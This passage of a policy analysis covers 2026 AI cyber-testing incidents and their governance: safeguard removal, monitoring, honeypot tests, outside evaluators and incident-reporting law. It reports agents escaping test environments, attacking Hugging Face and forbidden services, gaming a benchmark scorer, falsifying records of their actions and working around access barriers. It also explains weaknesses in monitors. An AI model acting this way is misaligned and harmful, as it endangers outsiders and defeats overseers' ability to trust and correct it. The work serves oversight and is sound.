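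Outsiders could test the controls by planting violations without telling the staff on duty, then measuring how many the monitors catch and how long it takes to stop each run. They could also measure how often harmless runs trigger an alert. OpenAI's August announcement of the new monitoring gave its cost but no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The remit of the assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes safeguards and monitoring systems, so they may be able to supply those figures.

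## How far safeguards need to come off, and who should approve it

To measure a model's hacking ability, testers usually have to switch off the filters and refusals that block hacking requests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted route in, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. With the safeguards on, AISI would probably have missed much of this jump in ability.

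In July, however, OpenAI had also switched off protections against the model's own misconduct. It isn't clear that measuring hacking ability requires this, and switching off fewer protections might have produced similar scores with much less danger.

### What the missing safeguards might have done

After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But those safeguards included classifiers that block exploit development, which was the task OpenAI had set, so leaving them on is little help to someone who needs the test result. OpenAI's findings on individual safeguards are more useful.

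A model's attacks on the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Neither filters out hacking requests, so testers could in principle keep both. OpenAI did not say in its August summary whether the model still solved as many tasks with them. If it solved far fewer, testers would have to weigh the extra safety against a less accurate measurement.

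Even a hundredfold reduction in attacks would not make a test of this size safe. If half of all runs would attack the infrastructure without these protections, 0.5% would still do so with them, or about 6 of the 1,200 agents on the message board. In July, a few successful agents were enough to endanger outsiders because they shared what they found with the rest.

OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they run, on some of the records from the incident. The system would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions. We can't tell from this what share of the dangerous actions it would have caught, or how many legitimate steps it would have flagged too. In a hacking test, attacks on the practice target are legitimate, and blocking them would make the measurement invalid.

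A flag on an old record also doesn't show what the agent would have done if it had been blocked. OpenAI separately tested how models respond to barriers such as access errors in mostly low-stakes office work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Some of the July agents would presumably have tried another route.

OpenAI's third finding was that its late-August monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. This estimate probably benefits from hindsight. To review past records, OpenAI had tuned its monitor to the behaviour seen in the incident, but it did not say how much of that tuning was in the monitor used for this estimate.

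Developers could get a fairer estimate by locking a monitor's settings before running it on another organisation's incident. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could each run their monitor on transcripts from the other's tests. They should report false alarms along with detections, since a monitor that flags everything would also have caught the July attack. The existing findings are a good reason to keep these safeguards on during tests, but they don't reliably show how often the safeguards would work.

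### Narrower ways to test

Testers can keep a monitor running while the misuse filters are off, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do. The monitor doesn't have to stop the model from writing exploits, so its main drawbacks are that it uses computing power and ends some runs on false alarms. Monitoring may become less dependable, because Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less evidence than Sol's did. But OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions were incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without the reasoning, so a monitor that reads both commands and reasoning should still catch many of the severe cases.

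Safeguards can also be set to record what they would have blocked while letting the model continue. One run can then measure the model's ability and show where the product's safeguards would first have stepped in. Records after that point are less informative, because a real block would have changed the rest of the run. Recording alone doesn't prevent harm during the test, so this setup suits a sealed environment, or one in which a person receives the alerts and can end the run.

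Another option is to simulate the tools. A second model writes the responses that real computers and websites would return, so nothing the agent does reaches a real system. Anthropic used this method on a model it had deliberately trained in 80 environments where cheating was possible. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's production models did, so it would have been reckless to run the experiment with live tools.

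Simulated tools are much better for studying conduct than for measuring ability. Whether an exploit works depends on the details of real software, which a model improvising the software's responses can only approximate. The agent may also notice that it is in a simulation. In an OpenAI simulation of everyday coding work, a judge model picking the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the original work, which was done by several models.

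Testers could also use fewer tasks that seem impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved nearly all the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. Removing those tasks would have removed much of the pressure to cheat, but also the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability. When OpenAI later gave Astra some of the hardest ones, Astra solved them legitimately in 1.3% of runs. That rate is low, but tests of a new model are supposed to find such changes.

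Testers could compromise by running unsolved tasks separately, under the strictest isolation and with a limit on reasoning effort. OpenAI found that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning effort mainly drove the incident. A limit would lower some scores, so testers would have to raise the limit in stages and check the agents' behaviour at each one.

The easiest measure is to state the scope of the test clearly in the prompt. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets or took related malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Stating the scope doesn't weaken a test of authorised hacking, but it can't replace the barrier,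 because at a rate of 0.4%, 5,000 runs would still produce about 20 violations.

### What the honeypot tests add

OpenAI's honeypot test used some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and included a forbidden shortcut: a second flag outside the authorised target, in a service belonging to the surrounding test system. Taking that flag requires about as much work as one of the easier ExploitGym tasks, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. During the test, the safeguards monitored the model's actions but did not block them.

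| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the forbidden service | 56% of tests (55.4% at maximum effort in the later system card) | None |
| Speculated about other agents and contacting them | 43% of a sample of runs | Under 4% |

Because the safeguards blocked neither model, the gap must come mostly from the models themselves. OpenAI said it had not built training environments for this test, although its training does penalise cheating in other tasks. Astra is the more capable hacker of the two, so the result suggests that a developer can make a model less likely to stray without making it worse at hacking.

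A result of zero does not rule out a real risk. In a hypothetical test of 300 runs, a model that takes the shortcut 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never taking it. The test also covers only two planted services. AISI's simulation presented a different opportunity to misbehave, in which outside projects appeared to be within reach, and Astra took it in 12% of runs when the instructions did not address it.

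Both results are hard to interpret because models often suspect a test. In the honeypot runs, Astra often wondered whether its task was intentionally impossible, and Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built. A suspicious model might avoid a trap it would otherwise fall into, or it might attack because it believes nothing is real, which is how Mythos 5 justified attacking real targets. AISI said its findings would be notably weaker evidence about real settings if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, and it was running further experiments to find out whether it does.

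OpenAI has continued to use the test, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a section on it. The company has updated some of its alignment tests since Astra's release, so later scores may not be comparable with those above. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model of that name as trained both to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the scope that researchers set. If that training works, testers may not have to choose between a model that refuses to hack and one that will attack anything.

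Honeypot results could help testers decide how much protection each version of a model needs. A model that behaved like Sol should never run near a live connection with its safeguards off. A clean result like Astra's is a reason to be more confident in the version tested.

### The argument over internet access

The best argument for allowing internet access during testing is that real attackers have it. A test without it could therefore underestimate what a model would do for a criminal, and defenders would prepare for too weak an attacker. AISI gave this reason for allowing internet access in July, and described such settings as common practice in frontier evaluations.

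The incident weakened that argument considerably. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but they can do that without being able to register accounts, publish code or message strangers. Testers could instead supply a fixed set of tools or saved copies of useful pages.

Open internet access can also make a test less realistic. OpenAI's agents, for example, went online and used the benchmark's public materials to cheat. A criminal attacking a hospital has no published answer key. If a model finds one, its score reflects its ability to search for answers as well as its ability to hack.

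AISI is building controls meant to preserve some realism by allowing certain connections and blocking the rest. OpenAI's package service was supposed to be such a narrow channel, but agents got past its limits. Testers who allow a limited connection therefore have to assume that the model will attack whatever enforces the limit.

Some hacking abilities are still hard to test safely, such as persuading a software maintainer to accept malicious code, because testers can't ethically try this on people who haven't agreed to take part. Simulated people, like those in AISI's October experiments, are a reasonable substitute, although they may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. For most other questions, the extra realism of an open connection no longer seems worth the risk.

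### Who should approve the removal

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing OpenAI's incident as a case of rogue AI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told AP, as quoted by Governance Intelligence. Governance Intelligence argued that who authorises safeguards and how companies govern their test environments are becoming questions for boards as well as technical teams.

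Approval to remove safeguards could come from the testing team, a safety body inside the same organisation, an outside party or a regulator. The comparison below, including the delays, is inferred from the published accounts of the incidents, because nobody can rerun the 2026 tests with a different approver.

| Approver | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident | Likely delay |
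|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | Unlikely to find the unknown flaws in the package service | Could have found the open connection by testing it | Could have found the faulty prompts by trying the intended solution | Hours |
| Internal safety body | Could have connected the warnings from May and June before tests resumed on 7 July | Could have caught the error only by demanding proof that the connection was closed | Could have reconsidered internet access after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Days |
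| Outside party | Could have questioned the restart, if it had access to internal records | Could have checked the connection, though Irregular was an outside party and missed it | Anthropic or OpenAI could have allowed classifiers to be off only with restricted internet access | Days to weeks |
| Regulator | Could have required a report on the June break-in before a restart | Could have required proof of isolation from every evaluator | Could have suspended similar tests after 21 July | Weeks or more for each test, less with standing approvals |

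The testing team knows the environment best and can check it most quickly. But people who want a test result may be too ready to accept the risk. AISI did not say in its announcement who judges whether internet access is justified. A team can also repeat an old decision, as AISI did, without noticing that a more capable model has changed the risks.

An internal safety body would be slower, but it could see warnings from several teams at once. This might have made the most difference at OpenAI, where early warnings got lost between teams. OpenAI already has parts of such a system. For Astra, it introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use, then restricted access for a period before making the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It is also specifying who can approve restarting a run. Requiring the same kind of approval before staff remove safeguards for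 a test would be a modest extension.

However, an internal body answers to an organisation that wants the test to go ahead. Hugging Face, the companies that Claude models broke into, and the developer Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no say in the tests and little to gain from them. This is the main reason to involve someone outside the organisation. Anthropic now serves as that outside party when a partner needs internet access to test an unreleased model.

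A second organisation may not catch a mistake. In Anthropic's own incidents, neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection. Outside approval would have helped only if someone had been responsible for testing the connection and reporting the result. Both Anthropic and AISI planned to have METR review their incidents, but a review afterwards can't prevent the first harm. A review beforehand would require outsiders to see unreleased models and sensitive security details, which developers may be reluctant to share quickly.

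A regulator could apply the same minimum conditions to every developer and evaluator. It might also notice a shared weakness, such as Irregular's environments, before several companies discovered it separately. Fortune (2026) asked the day after OpenAI's disclosure whether the incident would finally prompt AI safety regulation. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable mechanism, coordinated between government and industry, to control the pace of AI development. The proposal doesn't cover approval of individual tests, but a body that could verify a pause could plausibly check test conditions too. But a public approver would not automatically be more careful. AISI, a government institute, made one of the mistakes that approval is supposed to prevent.

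Delaying these tests also creates safety risks. Developers test models to learn which safeguards they need, and a model may already be running inside the company while they wait for approval. Training may also continue during the wait, so the approved test could measure an outdated version. A regulator that examined every test separately would make both problems worse.

Standing approvals would avoid much of this delay. An approver could clear a specific combination of model, environment, safeguards and connections, and testers could then use it as often as they liked. They would need new approval if any of those changed or if an alert remained unexplained. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed new approval before it resumed testing on 7 July, because it had rebuilt the package service and did not yet understand the earlier activity. AISI would have needed it when it moved to more capable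 models.

The level of approval could also depend on which safeguards are removed. A testing team could approve a sealed test that keeps its monitors and removes only the misuse filters, provided the team records proof that the internet connection is closed. Live internet access, a test without monitoring, or the use of a helpful-only model should require approval from someone outside the team. For models at OpenAI's Critical level, that person should probably come from outside the company, because a mistake could severely harm people who never accepted the risk.

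An approval rule is easy to break by accident if any employee can start a model with its safeguards off. Anthropic is building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new measures require. Developers could link such controls to the approval process, so that staff can't start a model in a configuration nobody has approved.

Someone also has to be available to answer the model's requests once the test begins. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated replies. In some cases its reasoning identified the replies as automated. A person who could refuse permission would catch some violations that no one approving the test beforehand could have foreseen.

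## Outside evaluators and independent investigations

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models. They can measure what a model does before release or find out why it caused harm afterwards. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders do more of both, but the companies still decided what the outsiders could see and, to different degrees, what they could publish.

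### Testing before release and investigating afterwards

OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered hacking, deception and long tasks done without human help. A team that measures hacking ability needs a version without the safeguards that block such work, enough time to try different approaches, and a clear account of which safeguards are still on. Evaluators often get less than this, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warned that limited access, information and time can make outside tests less rigorous. They also noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

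Better access to finished models would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, dates the summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June, the day agents in an OpenAI test took control of the package service. Most of the later attack came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

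Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, drew a similar conclusion in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures and monitoring, which outsiders can't assess by testing the model alone.

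An investigator has to explain behaviour that has already happened. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful act does not by itself establish misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason for it. Researchers who have studied alarming behaviour more closely have mostly found such reasons. Anthropic, however, first diagnosed its own incidents as an understandable mistake, then as recklessness after staff had experimented on the models. An investigator therefore must have the models involved and complete records of what they did, and must talk to the people who ran the test.

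### Evaluators as targets

An evaluator that can use a model without safeguards has something criminals would like to steal. It can also cause harm by accident, as AISI and Irregular did. In an August update on its security, METR (2026) sorted the data it holds into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

| Category | Information | Keys that give access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has made public | None |
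| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models | Public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results from private models, or records that include hidden reasoning | Unreleased models, hidden reasoning, and models without production safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents | None |

METR keeps the two most sensitive categories behind internal barriers. Its ranking seems to reflect the harm a leak would do to a developer more than to the public, since a release date is in the highest category and a key that would let a thief use an unrestricted model to attack people is one level below. METR acknowledged that the scheme is simplified. Evaluators could reasonably treat working access to a model without safeguards as a separate category.

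METR (2026) described many of its protections in February. Only researchers who work on a model's evaluation can prompt it or read its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename. Staff log in with physical security keys, usually from approved devices, and METR tests and audits its security at least once a year.

In March, attackers stole a key to public models from a researcher's personal cloud server, where these protections did not apply. They used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use enormous amounts of computing and produce many errors, and because the developer had provided the credits for free. The key gave the thieves only what any paying customer could buy, but the theft of a key to an unrestricted model might go unnoticed for the same reasons.

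In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to deceive its staff, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results that mistakenly included some sensitive records. An independent researcher reported the exposure, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

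Both failures came from exceptions to METR's usual arrangements. A small non-profit will find such exceptions harder to eliminate than a large developer would. Evaluators could avoid much of the risk, including theft, by leaving the model with the developer and working there, but the developer would then control their equipment, access and working conditions.

### The investigation at OpenAI

Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the first major outside investigation of the 2026 incidents. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and had seven specific questions to answer. They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, concentrating on 7 July onwards. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but it agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their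 work.

They found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could mislead it. Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical but joined because they thought it would help the others, and some falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

The outside team did more than confirm OpenAI's story. Its finding about motive corrected earlier accounts, which said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal answers. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged this error in its own coverage.

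Critics objected that three people had too little time and too narrow a remit for a truly independent inquiry. The investigators did not examine the warning signs during training, the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster, or OpenAI's response. Platformer noted that OpenAI had said little about what happened after the agents gained administrator access to the cluster, and the public has no outside account of this part of the incident, one of the most worrying.

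The investigators also couldn't use the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out resampling experiments like Anthropic's.

Another criticism was that OpenAI had influence over the report and the investigators' future access. OpenAI commented on drafts, and in response the team made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. A developer that dislikes a report can also decline to invite its authors back.

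The investigators responded mainly by disclosing these conditions. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. They also argued that bringing in outsiders early, while the developer is still working out what happened, is very valuable, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice when the data proved incomplete. It also shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

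These answers make the report more credible, but only on the questions it covers. It is good evidence about how the agents behaved in the days around the attack, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's staff responded well or whether the company's repairs will work.

Because there were so many records, the team relied on AI models to read most of them, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Platformer quoted the investigators as admitting that they could not rule out that Sol had misled them, although they had not noticed it lying. Future investigators could repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model. A company that doesn't want to send its records to a competitor could run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did during the intrusion.

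### Anthropic's agreement with METR

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents. The initial period is eight weeks, which the two organisations can agree to extend. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it considered necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators.

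This inquiry has a much broader stated scope than the one at OpenAI. It was useful even before it began, because Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. An organisation has a strong reason to search its records again if it expects outsiders to examine them.

It is too early to judge the results. METR had listed no report on these incidents by 5 November, although it had published other reviews of Anthropic's work. It does not appear to have released its findings by early December either. Eight weeks from the announcement fell in early November, but an extension would not be surprising because METR's proposal for such investigations allows for months of work.

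### Evaluators inside the company

Investigations start after harm has occurred. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards.

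Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Developer and evaluator | Team or duration | Main subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | METR publishes its assessments. Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
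| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with redaction of confidential information |
| OpenAI, METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Independent reports, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only |
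| OpenAI, Goodfire | Continuing collaboration | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Some findings, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what the two chief executives promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team uses Anthropic's workspace, equipment and internal tools. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower publishing rights.

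OpenAI's assessors work within narrower limits. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

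Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make training safer, but it should count less as oversight than an assessment written mainly for the public.

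In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Employees might be reluctant to report a problem under those conditions.

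An assessor who saw only models and test results could easily have missed some of the most important evidence about the July incident, which concerned how OpenAI's staff had handled the early warnings. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What the evaluators can publish

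Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain Apollo's working conditions an essential part of the pilot.

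Transluce's agreement is stricter and bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board's committee will receive the full findings. If the same rule had applied to the July investigation, the team could not have reported publicly on the model that did most of the damage. The rule protects research secrets, but it also keeps the public from seeing results about the models that outsiders have the least chance to test.

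Developers may also want to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems first. Security researchers often give software makers such time, and publicizing an unrepaired weakness in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. But there is less reason to delay findings that give attackers little help, such as a report that staff ignored an alert.

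Anthropic has given up more control. It cannot block METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The first results appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could still withhold evidence. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers advance faster.

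METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell where they have to trust METR, but they can't check its reasoning there. This is a serious limitation because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator at a second organisation with permission to see all the evidence could review the reasoning without making the hidden evidence public.

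### How independent the evaluators are

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators he proposed to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that auditing rules would probably require METR to withdraw because of such conflicts of interest.

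*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers provide access and tokens. In August METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million, so it doesn't need developers' fees to survive. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had discovered several new weaknesses.

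That work is good evidence that outsiders can be useful without legal authority, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority, because OpenAI had invited the reviewers and could have refused them. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after an unfavourable report. Until a similar rule applies to AI developers, an embedded evaluator's power comes mainly from the embarrassment a developer would face if it withdrew access.

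Evaluators also need skill, as well as independence and access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that their expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. If only a few organisations have this expertise, all developers will depend on the same few people, and strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

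On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed a regular process for incidents in which models act against their developers' or users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

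Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR documented 44 incidents in the report, including attempts to escape sandboxes, fabricate results and hide evidence. Logging such incidents consistently could show whether a type of behaviour is becoming more common.

METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would also look for the cause of the behaviour by checking whether any training runs had reinforced it, and would assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

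An independent investigation requires much deeper access than a pre-release test. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough studies, the developer would retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

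By this standard, the OpenAI investigation was only an initial inquiry. The investigators read many transcripts and questioned staff, but could not run the main model or assess the planned fixes. Anthropic's agreement allows more scope for a full investigation, and the quality of METR's eventual report will show how much of that scope METR could use.

Critics of the OpenAI investigation called for access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air accidents. Airlines and aircraft makers contribute expertise to its inquiries, but unlike OpenAI in August, they can't restrict investigators to agreed questions or decide what the final report leaves out. The comparison also supports a fixed severity threshold for starting an investigation, so that a company can't wait to see how embarrassing an incident is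 before inviting investigators.

Investigators of an AI incident can rerun the model from the point just before it went wrong, which aviation investigators can't do with a crashed aircraft. They can do this only if the developer preserves the model, its tools and its records and lets outsiders use them. A developer may have good reason to lock away a dangerous model after an incident, but it could give investigators supervised access in a sealed environment.

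## What governments and the law require

In 2026 the US government restricted the release of several models that can hack, but the restrictions did not set rules for how developers test such models. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to notify authorities of certain incidents, but probably not most of the incidents that happened in 2026. When a test reaches someone else's computer, prosecutors and victims have to rely largely on computer misuse laws written for human intruders.

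### Who may release a model

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, is to use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The government would therefore get access before the partners in a programme like Glasswing, not just before the public. The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

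Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issuing an export-control directive to Anthropic. The directive ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The government cited national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. Because complying selectively would have been difficult, it cut off every customer, and it restored access on 1 July.

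The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted use inside the company as well as release. As worded, it would also have stopped AISI's foreign staff from testing the models. But it restricted access by nationality and did not address whether a test was properly contained.

OpenAI also limited its next release. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer the GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but considered it the best way to get wider access approved.

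Several commentators concluded that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed that the voluntary programme was really a form of preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

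Just Security, a legal journal, explained that the order itself could not have created a licence requirement because it did not invoke a power granted by Congress. Courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to require permits without such a power. This is a good argument about the order, but it offers developers little protection, because export controls already have a basis in statute and a company that has seen them used against a competitor may agree to a "voluntary" request.

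"Licensing" describes the pressure on developers well, but it makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A developer whose model crosses a classified threshold may be unable to read the criteria, receive a decision or appeal against it, all of which a licence applicant can normally do.

The system would have done little to prevent the 2026 incidents. Like a pre-release test, it would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model, because its 30-day period ends with a planned release to partners. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still in development, but the order does not require this before they give the model hacking tasks.

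### What government testers can demand

CAISI belongs to NIST, which is part of the US Commerce Department. It tests models with their developers' cooperation, and the executive order gave it no power to demand models. The order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered and mentioned NIST only as the channel for consulting the Commerce Department.

AISI has a similar position in Britain. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Neither body appears to have a statutory right to inspect a model or stop a developer's test. Their influence depends on their expertise and developers' willingness to share models with them.

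Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can request documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. It could therefore compel some of the access that METR and other outside assessors now receive by invitation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists further powers, including requiring a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, requesting that it withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

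These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that the unit that exercises them had 36 people. A unit that size probably can't examine many developers in depth at once. RUSI said developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. AISI can't fine anyone, which may be one reason developers let it test models with their safeguards off.

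### Which incidents developers must report

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has required reports since August 2025. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a developer can meet that requirement, and developers who don't follow the Code must still comply with the Act.

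| Rule | Internal tests of unreleased models | Reportable incidents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unclear, because the Act exempts models used only for research or testing before release | Serious incidents, which in the Code include serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and five days for a first report on a cybersecurity breach under the Code |
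| California, SB 53 | Covered, but only if the incident meets a narrow definition | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Covered in the same way | The same definition as in California | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, with the same 24-hour rule |

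The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
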